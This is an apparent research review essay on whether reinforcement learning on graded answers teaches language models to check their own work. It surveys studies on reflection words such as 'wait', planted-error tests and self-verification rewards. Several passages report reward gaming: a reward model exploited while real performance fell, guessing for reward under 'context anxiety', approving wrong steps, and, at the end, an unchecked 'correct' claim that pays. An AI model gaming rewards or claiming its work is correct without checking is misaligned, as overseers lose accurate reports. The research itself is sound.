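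In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied zero-RL to a trillion-parameter model, which reached 89.1% on AIME 2024 in the first of three stages of reinforcement learning. They list self-verification among the behaviors that emerged without explicit supervision. Their evidence is an example in which the model calculates how much liquid a horizontal cylindrical tank holds, compares its result with a standard formula, and reviews an integral it had used earlier. This is self-verification, but all the methods agree, so it only confirms an answer that was already right.

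In some of their other examples, the same model guesses instead of checking. Asked how many triangles there are in a 10 × 10 grid with one diagonal drawn, it cites the time it has invested and makes "an educated guess" of 20, based on a false rule that an n × n grid has 2n triangles. The right answer is 110, because every pair of one horizontal and one vertical line forms a triangle with the diagonal unless the two lines meet on it. Testing the rule on a 2 × 2 grid, which has six triangles and not four, would have exposed the mistake. Tang and colleagues use the term "context anxiety" for this habit of guessing when the model seems to be running out of room. They attribute it to the reward system, because an output without a properly formatted answer gets no reward, while a guess is sometimes right.

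Scale may matter too. Tang and colleagues found that a smaller model, with 104 billion parameters, needed a hand-designed reward to guide it toward structured formatting and self-verification. They take this as evidence that larger models develop such strategies on their own. Even within one research project, then, rewarding right answers didn't reliably produce self-verification.

Tang and colleagues' results also weaken the case that longer responses are a sign of checking. The model's responses kept growing even on easy questions that it already answered perfectly. They trace this "length inertia" to a training formula that sums the contributions of all tokens, which gives long right answers more influence than short ones. When they averaged over the tokens in each response instead, the smaller model's responses stopped growing. In another test on the smaller model, raising the output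 limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response length but barely improved the reward. R1-Zero's responses also became much longer when DeepSeek doubled its limit, though its accuracy jumped too.

After the first stage, Tang and colleagues had the model generate several solutions to each problem, picked the shortest correct one, and cut the parts the model judged redundant, including repeated verification steps. They then fine-tuned the original base model on the shortened solutions. The resulting model scored 92.3% on AIME 2024, up from 89.1%. Fine-tuning on selected correct answers could have helped for other reasons, but much of the repeated checking was evidently unnecessary.

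### No run with a worse grader

None of these projects trained the same model on the same problems, once with a more accurate grader and once with a less accurate one, and then compared how it checked its own work. Tang and colleagues switched graders partway through because the problems had become harder, moving from matching rules to a language model that compared each response with the reference answer. They don't report how often the model checked its own work under either grader.

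DeepSeek's closest experiment concerns reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward to score well without doing what its developers want. When Guo and colleagues trained with a learned reward model for helpfulness, the reward rose while performance on competitive programming problems fell. They then used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second round of reinforcement learning. For tasks without a reliable reward signal, such as writing, they relied on human annotation and ran only hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning. These results support their view that pure reinforcement learning needs a reliable grader. They don't show that a poor grader discourages checking, because Guo and colleagues don't report what happened to the model's checks as its performance fell.

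A large developer could have afforded a direct comparison. R1-Zero's training took about 198 hours on 512 processors. Guo and colleagues put the cost at $202,000, and a smaller model would have cost less.

R1-Zero's existing outputs could also provide some evidence. The model trained in a single run on tasks graded by answer matching, program tests and multiple choice. If accurate grading is what makes checking worthwhile, self-verification should have increased most on the tasks where wrong work was least likely to pass. The comparison would be rough, because the subjects differ in more than their graders, and someone would have to identify actual checks in the transcripts. Guo and colleagues published only overall word counts, which can't show whether checking increased faster in mathematics than in science, or whether it caught any errors.

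## Whether reinforcement learning created the behavior

R1-Zero's count of reflective words started above zero, so its base model probably wrote some before reinforcement learning began. If so, rewarding right answers may have strengthened a habit the model had learned from its training text. Several groups have looked for self-checking in models that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning, and one group has traced the word "wait" through the histories of 120 models.

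### Checking in base models

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, used R1-Zero's template to give 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero. It produced reflective passages even before reinforcement learning. On a problem about a dog-walking business, it rejected a solution, wrote "Let's check if we made an error", and went back to the problem's conditions. On one about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking", started again, and stated the right formula. A response about sines contains "Aha!", but there the model had only found an identity to use and wasn't checking anything.

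Liu and colleagues counted such passages by searching for 15 expressions, such as "recheck" and "think again", and having another language model confirm that the response was reflective. They left out "wait" because it produced too many false positives, so their counts can't be compared with R1-Zero's later surge in that word. They also counted a question as showing reflection if any of eight responses to it did. If 5% of responses were reflective, about a third of the questions would count. Their results establish that the behavior existed before R1-Zero's training, but not that it was common. Liu and colleagues also found it more often in R1-Zero than in the base model, so training increased it.

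Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, found that a much smaller pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reflected unprompted in only about 0.6% of its answers to MATH-500 problems. They then took solutions by a fine-tuned version, cut each one off just before the word "wait", and had the pretrained model continue. It reflected in 18.6% of cases, while the fine-tuned version reflected in nearly all of its own solutions. The fine-tuned version had learned by imitating a reasoning model's outputs, so this gap doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds.

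Zhu and colleagues also found that the pretrained model's internal activations differ depending on whether it is about to reflect. They take this as strong evidence that the capability develops in pretraining. But activations just before a word have to carry information about which word comes next, so some difference would appear for almost any word.

Even a rate of 0.6% gives reinforcement learning a few examples of reflection to learn from. Each of R1-Zero's training steps used 512 outputs, so about three per step would contain reflection at that rate. If those outputs were right more often than the others, GRPO could begin to reinforce reflection from the first step.

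The ability to recover from a mistake seems to develop gradually during pretraining. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), Essential AI tested 40 checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) of OLMo-2, a family of open models. Each test gave a checkpoint a question along with reasoning that contained a mistake, usually followed by "Wait,", and recorded whether it still reached the right answer. Of the 240 pairings of a checkpoint with one of six datasets, 231 showed at least one recovery when the faulty reasoning came from another source, and 154 did when the reasoning was the model's own.

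Recovering once is a weak test, since some datasets had more than 8,000 items. The trends are more informative. Checkpoints with more pretraining pointed out mistakes more often, both in planted reasoning and in their own. They improved less consistently at fixing their own mistakes, partly because the researchers kept only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had failed.

The researchers supplied the word "Wait,", so they tested whether a model can continue a check, not whether it would start one. Without the word, later checkpoints still recovered more often, but mostly without mentioning an error. Essential AI counts these recoveries as implicit reflection, though the model may have just solved the problem again. OLMo-2 seldom writes the word on its own. Kou and colleagues found "wait" only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens in the 7-billion-parameter base model's answers to MATH-500,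 and not at all after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The next generation, OLMo-3, often writes "wait", and Kou and colleagues found that the change came during mid-training, a later phase of next-token training on selected data. The word appeared at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens at the pretraining checkpoints they tested, and 4.03 times after mid-training. The mid-training data included reasoning traces, which are records of models thinking through problems. Not every new "wait" introduced a check, since a panel of annotators judged 15 of 27 sampled occurrences from this stage to be reflective.

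Fine-tuning on reasoning traces had a similar effect. Of 14 models trained this way from base models that did not write the word, 13 wrote it afterward. If reinforcement learning had shaped the models that produced the traces, some of the checking learned from those traces may still come from reinforcement learning.

### Why the same training helps Qwen more than Llama

Differences between base models may explain why the same reinforcement learning can have very different effects. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, trained on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A program can therefore grade the result exactly. Qwen improved far more than Llama under identical training.

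The researchers looked for four habits in Qwen's and Llama's reasoning: verification, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backward from the target. Qwen already showed these habits before reinforcement learning, while Llama mostly lacked them. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on examples that displayed the habits. After the same reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's performance. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well as examples with right ones, as long as they displayed the habits.

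Exact grading was therefore not enough for the unprimed Llama, which rarely sampled the behaviors that could have earned it more reward. But verification is unusually useful in Countdown. Much of the game is trying a combination and comparing the result with the target, so a model that doesn't compare can hardly play. Verification may help less on problems that a model can solve in one pass.

Mathematical knowledge probably matters too. Liu and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning to train three versions of Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics. The original model's average score on five benchmarks rose from 3.3% to 6.8%. A version with extra pretraining on mathematical text rose from 6.0% to 14.8%, and one that had also seen many questions followed by their solutions rose from 0.1% to 20.7%. They didn't measure checking in these runs, so the extra text may have supplied facts and methods,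 habits of reasoning, or both.

### Longer answers without more checking

R1-Zero's responses grew much longer during training, and people often read this as a sign that it was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues argue that some of the growth may come from the GRPO formula itself. As they write it, the formula divides each output's contribution by its length, so each token in output i gets the weight

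$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

where A_i is the output's advantage and |o_i| is its number of tokens. In the earlier example, with 4 right answers among 16, each wrong answer had an advantage of −0.58. Each token of a 500-token wrong answer then gets a weight of about −0.0012, and each token of a 5,000-token wrong answer gets about −0.00012. Training discourages the tokens of the long wrong answer only a tenth as much, so wrong answers tend to get longer. For right answers the effect is reversed, because the tokens of a short one get more reinforcement. A long check inside a right answer therefore dilutes the reinforcement for each of its tokens.

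Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes GRPO's division by response length and by the standard deviation of the rewards. Under both, responses grew longer as the reward rose, so the division by length doesn't explain all of the growth. But under GRPO, responses kept growing after the reward had nearly leveled off, and wrong answers on test problems were much longer than under Dr. GRPO. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

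Removing that division can cause a different problem, the "length inertia" seen in Ring-Zero. So under either formula, responses can get longer even if the model checks its work no more than before.

Liu and colleagues also measured how much longer R1-Zero's answers were than the base model's on the same 500 questions.

| Type of response | DeepSeek-V3-Base, average characters | R1-Zero, average characters |
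|---|---|---|
| Right | 621 | 4,965 |
| Wrong | 1,039 | 8,206 |

Right and wrong answers both grew about eightfold in length. The bias favors short right answers and long wrong ones, so it can't directly explain why R1-Zero's right answers grew so much. They may be longer partly because R1-Zero solved harder questions that the base model had failed. The bias could also have lengthened right answers indirectly, because the model can't identify in advance which of its answers will be wrong.

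If R1-Zero's training outputs also grew about eightfold, that growth alone could account for the five- to sevenfold rise in its reflective words.

### What training did to "wait"

Kou and colleagues studied 18 zero-RL runs that started from base models lacking "wait". Only General-Reasoner, which started from Qwen3-4B, began producing the word. They suggest that "wait" was latent in that base, whose later pretraining included more science, code, reasoning and synthetic data. But when they trained the same base with their own version of GRPO, it produced "wait" only 0.03 times per 1,000 tokens by the end, so the base alone can't explain General-Reasoner's result.

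Where the base model already wrote "wait", both released zero-RL runs that Kou and colleagues examined made the word more frequent. In OLMo-3's run, its frequency peaked at 17.0 per 1,000 tokens and ended at about two and a half times the base's. In the run for MiMo-7B, a Xiaomi model, it rose from 4.95 to 6.62. Kou and colleagues then trained the OLMo-3 base themselves for 400 steps, with and without a small penalty for drifting from the starting model (the KL penalty). The table gives the frequency of "wait" at step 400 as a multiple of the base's.

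| Run from the OLMo-3 base | All responses | Responses that finished within the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Released run | 1.58 | 1.70 |
| Their GRPO, small KL penalty | 0.97 | 1.13 |
| Their GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.81 | 0.93 |

By the criteria fixed in advance, the run without a penalty didn't amplify the word, and the result for the run with a small penalty was inconclusive. Neither came close to the released run, so the penalty probably isn't the main reason for the difference. The runs also differed in other parts of the recipe, and the comparison doesn't show which part mattered.

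In another experiment, Kou and colleagues took a model that didn't use the word, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and fine-tuned it on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait,". The model then wrote "wait" 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, it didn't write the word once in about three million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the length limit and received no reward, so training might have removed the word by favoring shorter responses. But the word also disappeared when they raised the limit from 3,072 to 8,192 tokens.

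This result doesn't show that reinforcement learning removes useful checks, because the researchers had added "Wait," to the start of sentences in ordinary solutions. The model may have learned the word without learning to check anything. About a fifth of its responses also got stuck in loops at the longer limit. If those responses contained the word especially often, GRPO would have discouraged it along with the loops.

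### The planted-error test

A higher count of "wait" could mean that a model notices more mistakes or that it writes the word more often everywhere. To separate these possibilities, Kou and colleagues took correct partial solutions and planted an arithmetic error in a copy of each. They had OLMo-3 continue both versions and recorded whether it wrote a revision marker within two sentences. The table gives the results for "wait" alone.

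| Partial solution | Base model wrote "wait" | Model after released zero-RL run wrote "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| With a planted error | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| Without one | 19.9% | 25.4% |

The base model already wrote "wait" more than twice as often after an error as after correct work, and training widened the gap. The researchers summarize the gap with d′, a standard measure of how well a signal separates two conditions, which is zero if the signal is equally common in both. For "wait", d′ rose from 0.77 to 1.29. They had wrongly predicted that the word would lose its connection with errors as it became more common.

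Reinforcement learning had less effect on OLMo-3 models that developers had first fine-tuned on reasoning traces than it had in the zero-RL run. In the zero-RL run, d′ for any revision marker rose from 0.57 to 1.09. In the fine-tuned models, it rose from 0.82 to 1.02 at 7 billion parameters and fell from 0.97 to 0.86 at 32 billion. Fine-tuning may already have taught those models much of what the zero-RL model learned through rewards.

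In the payoff model's terms, the zero-RL run seems to have raised d, the chance that a check catches a wrong answer. The evidence comes from only one training run and from planted arithmetic errors, which may be easier to notice than a model's own mistakes. A model can also write "wait" without fixing the error. In a separate comparison of 60 sentences, a panel of annotators estimated that the share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% in the base model to 15.9% late in training. The later figure had a wide uncertainty range, from 4.4% to 36%.

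Two language models labeled the same sentences. One model's labels showed a rise in the share of revisions, as the annotators' did. The other's showed a fall, from 26.0% to 12.9%, because it had labeled too many of the base model's sentences as revisions. Studies that rely on a language model to label reflection could therefore get even the direction of a change wrong.

### Whether the reward favored checking

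If a base model already has a habit of checking, reinforcement learning didn't create it, but training on outcomes could still strengthen it, leave it alone or remove it. According to the skip-checking argument, the habit should shrink wherever the argument's assumptions hold. In OLMo-3's released run, which rewarded only outcomes, the word "wait" became more common and more closely tied to errors. Although the habit began in mid-training, its growth is evidence against the general claim that outcome rewards suppress checking.

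The rise in d′ suggests that noticing errors helped OLMo-3 earn reward, since d′ would not have risen if training had merely made "wait" more common everywhere. More frequent use of the word would be weaker evidence on its own, because training can amplify a base model's habits even when the reward has nothing to do with correctness. Training also seems to have reinforced many uses of "wait" that did no checking. On one problem that the model solved both before and after training, its use of the word rose from 10 to 36 occurrences, including "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which restates a value that was already right.

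The runs that improved without "wait" are weaker evidence for the opposite view than they seem, because their gains in accuracy overstate how much the models' reasoning improved. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves 69.0% of MATH-500 given only the question, 50.6% with its developers' intended template, and none with R1-Zero's template. In one of the 18 runs, Kou and colleagues measured the same base model at 16.9% before training and 76.0% after. The two groups sampled answers differently, so their numbers are only roughly comparable. But most of that 59-point gain could come from learning to answer reliably in the expected format, which requires little checking.

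Some of these models may also have checked their work using other phrases. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models tend to use phrases such as "double-check" and "re-evaluate", while Llama models often write "think again". Kou and colleagues searched for several alternatives at the start of sentences in their own runs, which began from Qwen2.5-Math. Almost all the matches were "however", which may introduce a correction or simply a contrast. The search would have missed phrases in the middle of a sentence.

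The graders in all these mathematics runs checked final answers, yet "wait" became much more common in the released OLMo-3 and MiMo runs, changed little or declined in GRPO runs from the same OLMo-3 base, and disappeared from the model that had learned it as a sentence opener. Accurate grading alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model writes the word more often. It might still make models better at noticing errors, whether or not they write "wait". Kou and colleagues report the planted-error test only for the released OLMo-3 models. Running it on their GRPO models, and counting corrections instead of markers, would show whether those models became better at catching mistakes while writing "wait" less often.

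## Whether the re-checking finds and fixes errors

A model can write "wait" where re-checking makes sense and still give the answer it would have given anyway. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined how often re-checking changes the answer in eight models' reasoning.

### After the first answer

The eight models have between 7 and 685 billion parameters, and one is a later version of DeepSeek-R1. Developers had trained four with reinforcement learning and four to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. Each model wrote 3,427 solutions to problems from five mathematics sets: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, OlympiadBench and MATH-500. Another language model then marked every line that gave an answer to the problem, even a provisional one. People reviewed 426 of these candidate answers and accepted 94%.

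Kang and colleagues define reflection as the text after a model's first candidate answer, and they classify each stretch between two candidates by how the answer changes. A reflection is confirmatory if a right answer stays right or the model repeats the same wrong one. It is corrective if a wrong answer becomes right. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and mostly under 2% were corrective. Reflection made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model (the averages in the paper's appendix give a range of 15% to 41%). Final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 points more accurate than first candidates.

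The low share of corrective reflections understates how useful checking was, because a right first answer leaves nothing to correct and a model may confirm the same answer several times. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B gave about seven candidate answers per solution, and its accuracy rose from 92.2% at the first candidate to 97.4% at the end. There was less than one net correction per hundred reflections, but the number of wrong answers fell by two thirds.

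A more informative measure is the number of wrong first answers the model corrected minus the number of right ones it made wrong, as a share of all its wrong first answers. The table shows this share for four of the models, calculated from their averages over the five sets.

| Model | First candidate right | Final answer right | Net share of errors removed | Tokens up to first candidate | Tokens after it |
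|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 7,918 | 3,305 |
| Magistral-Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% | 9,465 | 6,477 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% | 7,189 | 3,114 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% | 6,149 | 1,259 |

Reflection helped most on OlympiadBench, where final answers were 3.4 to 8.6 points more accurate than first candidates. On AIME 2024, the change ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 2.1. Part of the gap between the two benchmarks may come from misread first candidates, which are easier to misread on OlympiadBench because its answers take more varied forms than AIME's whole numbers. The models also tended to re-check more on easy problems than on hard ones.

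Kang and colleagues also cut off the reflection by training a small model to detect candidate answers and stopping Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first one. This reduced token use by 29.9% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. Reflection therefore seems to have raised this model's accuracy by a few points, though the detector may sometimes have stopped the reasoning too early.

Much of the text after the first answer is still unnecessary. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) deleted the question from a 14-billion-parameter model's input after its first answer, then let it continue. The remaining reasoning shrank by 31% to 53%, depending on the dataset, and accuracy hardly changed. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 66.7%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

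Dang and colleagues also found that models reason for longer when their worked-out answer differs from the one they give when made to answer immediately. DeepSeek-R1 used 23.6% more tokens on the half of the AIME 2024 problems where the two answers conflicted more. But R1's immediate answers to these problems were right only 3.3% of the time, so a conflict is little evidence that the worked-out answer is wrong. So some re-checking may start for reasons that have little to do with whether the answer is wrong.

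### Checks before the first answer

The method in *First Try Matters* misses any check that a model makes before its first candidate answer. A model solving the equation with three false roots might substitute each root back into it and drop the false ones before stating any sum. That check would have prevented a wrong answer, but the method would count the result as a correct first try. Every model produced more than half of its tokens before the first candidate, so the method could have missed many such checks.

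Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. In the 7-billion-parameter model, better first candidate answers accounted for 7.7 points of the improvement and reflection for 0.1. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches models to be right on the first attempt. But first attempts could have improved because the models got better at checking along the way, which limits what the study can show about training. Both models had also learned to reflect by imitating DeepSeek-R1 before the reinforcement learning began, so they are a poor guide to what happened in R1-Zero.

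Training models to imitate reflection also seems to improve their first attempts. Kang and colleagues collected correct solutions by Qwen3-8B and made six versions of the training set, cutting the solutions off at the first candidate answer in one version, the second in the next, and so on up to the sixth. They then fine-tuned two other models on each version. Every version had 28 million tokens, so those with more reflection covered fewer problems. Models trained on solutions with six candidates scored 4.05 points higher on average than models trained on solutions with one. Better first candidates accounted for 3.75 of those points and reflection for 0.3, even though the six-candidate models wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per solution. When the training solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 instead, reflection contributed more, 1.15 points out of 3.8.

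Kang and colleagues suggest that training on solutions with more reflection helps a model solve new problems by showing it several routes to the same answer. The original training solutions gave the models little chance to learn correction, because each contained the right answer more than six times. The researchers therefore built more datasets, in which the share of solutions containing a real correction ranged from none to all. Changing this share made no clear difference, and across all these datasets the two models followed a wrong candidate answer with a right one only 3.6% to 5.9% of the time.

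### Why a rarely corrective check can still pay

Under the payoff model, if the grader is exact and there is no penalty for tokens, any check that raises accuracy on balance increases the expected reward, however rarely it changes an answer. Qwen3-8B used 3,305 tokens of reflection per solution and gained 3.5 points. If the reward for a correct answer is 1, stopping at the first answer would give Qwen3-8B a higher average reward only if the developer deducted more than about 0.01 per thousand tokens. The threshold is about 0.005 for Magistral-Small, which wrote twice as much reflection for a slightly smaller gain.

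R1-Zero's reward had no such deduction, so it didn't penalize redundant checks and could favor checks that seldom corrected anything.

### Second attempts at open-ended tasks

Mathematics problems have one right answer, which may make errors easier to repair. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) used a task with strict rules but many acceptable answers. They asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions used in psychology. The best-known item says that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, then asks for the price of the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. A valid new item needs a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and must not be copied from the published tests.

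The models attempted four items in each of 64 sessions, and three language models judged the results. Only 59 of the 256 items were valid. The researchers then told each model which of its items had failed, had it explain why and write advice for itself, and let it try again. The average pass rate rose from 0.230 to 0.441, so the second attempt replaced about 27% of the failed items with valid ones. When the second attempt also failed, it failed in the same way as the first 85.36% of the time, compared with 74.69% if the failures had been drawn at random from the usual mix.

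In one session, OpenAI's o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads that double every day, reasoning that it wasn't part of any Cognitive Reflection Test. The riddle is a standard item on that test. After reflecting on the failure, the model gave the same justification and chose the same riddle again.

Weatherhead and colleagues argue that most of the improvement came from letting the models try again. Asking for replacements without advice worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice, and models marketed for their reasoning had no advantage. Repairs were more common when models had to find and adapt an existing trick question (the pass rate rose from 0.289 to 0.602) than when they had to invent one (0.172 to 0.281).

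The judges found the failures in this study, so it measures only whether models can repair errors that somebody else points out. A model checking its own items would have to notice the problem first and would presumably do worse. The judges also agreed only moderately with human raters. Because the study compares finished models on one task, it can't show whether training weakened their ability to make repairs or just failed to improve it.

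### How accurate a check has to be

A model doesn't need to be a good checker to benefit from checking, provided it can throw away a rejected step and try again. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, prove this for a simplified kind of step-by-step reasoning. Suppose that each new step is right with probability μ. The model's check rejects a right step with probability e₋ and accepts a wrong one with probability e₊, and the model redoes every step it rejects. The step it finally accepts is right with probability

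$$\frac{\mu(1-e_-)}{\mu(1-e_-)+(1-\mu)\,e_+}$$

This is greater than μ exactly when e₋ + e₊ < 1. A check that accepts and rejects steps at random has e₋ + e₊ = 1, so any check that is better than random raises accuracy if the model has unlimited attempts.

For example, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete ten steps without an error about 35% of the time. Suppose it adds a poor check that rejects 20% of right steps and accepts half of the wrong ones, and retries the steps it rejects. The chance of an error-free solution rises to about 51%, and the model attempts about 13 steps on average instead of 10.

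This condition is easier to meet than Reitich's, under which an accurate model could easily do worse by checking. That is because when the check rejects a correct step here, the model makes a fresh attempt, and a model that is usually right will usually be right again. The theorem depends on those attempts being fresh. Retrying helps less when models repeat their original mistake, as they often did in *Illusions of reflection*. Yu and colleagues also show that the check must reject fewer correct steps if a rejection is a sign that the model doesn't understand the problem.

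Yu and colleagues then trained very small transformers, the type of network that language models use, to multiply integers and solve Sudoku puzzles. The models had 1 to 16 million parameters and used no natural language. The researchers first taught them by example to work in steps and label each one right or wrong. This training alone made some of the smaller models better at multiplication, even with the checks switched off during the test. The researchers then trained the models with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

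In multiplication, models trained with GRPO rejected fewer right steps but accepted more wrong ones, which Yu and colleagues call an "optimistic bias". They explain that false rejections use up the limited number of attempts allowed in training. A model can also avoid false rejections by approving more steps, right or wrong, which is easier to learn than telling the two apart. Accuracy rose on numbers of the lengths used in training but hardly changed on longer ones.

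In another version of the experiment, the models could leave a check blank. When the researchers trained a model at a temperature of 1.25, so that it sampled more randomly and explored more, GRPO made it check frequently, especially on long multiplications. At a temperature of 1, checks stayed rare. The grader was exact in both cases, so exact grading was not enough to make checking frequent.

These results suggest that a model can learn to check more often without learning to check better. In the planted-error test, however, OLMo-3 did become better at distinguishing errors from correct work. OLMo-3 is hundreds of times larger and reasons in ordinary language, and Yu and colleagues say that more research is needed on how far their findings apply to such models.

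### Rewarding the check itself

A developer can reward a model directly for checking an answer correctly, as well as for the answer itself, because the program that grades the answer can also grade the model's verdict on it. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Trust, But Verify* with a method called RISE.

RISE has a model solve problems, then asks it to critique and score some of its own solutions. A program scores each solution 1 if the final answer is right, −0.5 if it is wrong, and −1 if the answer isn't in the required box. The model gets one reward for a right solution and another for giving a solution the same score as the program did. Each training update uses both the solutions and the critiques. The baseline, Zero-RL, used the same base models, problems and settings but rewarded only the solutions. The table gives averages over five mathematics sets. Verification accuracy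 is how often the model's score for its own solution matched the program's.

| Base model | Problems solved, Zero-RL | Problems solved, RISE | Verification accuracy, Zero-RL | Verification accuracy, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.0% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.5% | 33.5% | 35.8% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% | 42.9% | 46.6% | 69.2% |

The Zero-RL models were poor judges of their own work. A model that gave all its solutions full marks would have a verification accuracy equal to its solving accuracy, and the Zero-RL models beat that by only 3 to 5 points. Training on thousands of exactly graded answers had evidently not taught them to recognize their mistakes when asked. They may still have had the ability, since they had never practiced this kind of scoring and may have noticed some errors while solving that they missed in a separate review.

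The RISE scores need similar care, because a model that fails most problems can score well at verification by marking every solution wrong. The 1.5B model solved 24.4% of the problems, so marking every solution wrong could have matched the program up to 75.6% of the time, slightly more often than the model's actual verdicts did. But on MATH-500, where the model solved 54.6% of the problems, it could not have reached its verification accuracy of 75.9% by giving every solution the same verdict. The two larger models also did better on average than they could have by that method. RISE did teach the models to tell right solutions from wrong ones, though the improvement is smaller than the table suggests.

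One printed example shows a poor check. The problem is to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 whose digits are all 0 or 2. The Zero-RL model answers 222, then verifies only that 222 is even and that its digits add up to a multiple of 3. A multiple of 30 must also be divisible by 5, which 222 is not. The RISE model answers 2,220 and checks that it ends in 0 and that its digits add up to a multiple of 3.

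*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares three groups of models. The first group received GRPO rewards only for judging whether their own solutions were right. Half of the solutions in each training batch were right and half were wrong, so approving or rejecting every solution would have been correct only half the time. The second group, the baseline, earned rewards only for right answers, as in ordinary RLVR. The third group alternated between the two rewards. The first two groups started from instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models and trained for 1,000 steps.

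Chen and colleagues compared how well the models could verify by having them judge solutions from a separate small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The solving rates are averages over six sets of mathematics problems.

| Model size | Verification before training | Verification, answer reward | Verification, verification reward | Solving, answer reward | Solving, verification reward | Solving, alternating rewards |
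|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't teach a model to verify. Their results support this for the two smaller models, one of which got worse at verification. But rewarding the 7-billion-parameter model for correct answers improved its verification by 4.4 points, nearly as much as rewarding it for verification did. With only three model sizes, it is hard to tell whether larger models learn verification more readily from training on answers. The 7B Zero-RL model in the RISE experiments was still poor at verification, but there it was scoring its own solutions.

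Training with the verification reward also made models about as good at solving problems as training with the answer reward did. For the smallest model, this is partly because training on answers helped so little. When Chen and colleagues took a vote over that model's many attempts at each MATH-500 problem, it scored 52.2% before training, 54.2% after training on answers and 55.2% after training on verification. The 7-billion-parameter model did clearly better on AIME 2025 after training on answers (18.1%) than after training on verification (11.7%).

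The models trained to verify also wrote less. The 7B model averaged 1,152 tokens per problem, compared with 4,458 for the one trained on answers. Chen and colleagues believe the shorter solutions contain better checks.

They tested this belief by planting mistakes in partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asking the 7B models to continue. The model trained to verify recovered and reached the right answer significantly more often than the original model, while the model trained on answers did only marginally better than the original. This test measured whether the model overcame an error, whereas the OLMo-3 test recorded whether it reacted to one.

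A model can learn to judge its solutions without writing out a check. In *LaSeR*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models so that the probability they assign to one unused token, right after finishing a solution, predicts the solution's reward. They report that this improved both the models' reasoning and their assessment of their own answers, using at most one extra token. A model may therefore have usable information about whether its answer is right even when its reasoning contains no check.

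RISE and *Learning to Self-Verify* both show that rewarding answers alone leaves much verification skill untaught, even with an exact grader. The solving scores suggest this may be because better verification adds little to the reward for answers, so training on answers reinforces it only weakly. This explanation is simpler than the skip-checking argument, which holds that the reward discourages checks. RISE raised the 7B model's verification accuracy by 22.6 points over the baseline but its solving accuracy by only 1.2. The benefit could be larger for a model that acts on its verdicts. When the RISE 7B model answered each problem four times and weighted the votes by its own scores, its accuracy was 1.9 points higher than with a simple majority vote.

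## What happens when the grader is made less reliable

In the RISE and *Learning to Self-Verify* experiments, researchers changed what the grader rewarded but kept its grading exact. To test whether accurate grading is what makes it worthwhile for a model to check its work, researchers need to keep the model and problems the same and make the grader less accurate. Few have run anything like this experiment. Bottman and Oblomkov came closest, deliberately leaving one kind of claim unchecked when assigning rewards.

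### Paying for an unchecked claim

The paper's bug-finding task gives a reward of b for answering "correct", which is not checked, and r for a confirmed counterexample. On a buggy function, falsely answering "correct" always gets b, while trying to find a counterexample gets r only with probability p, the rate at which the model's counterexamples work.

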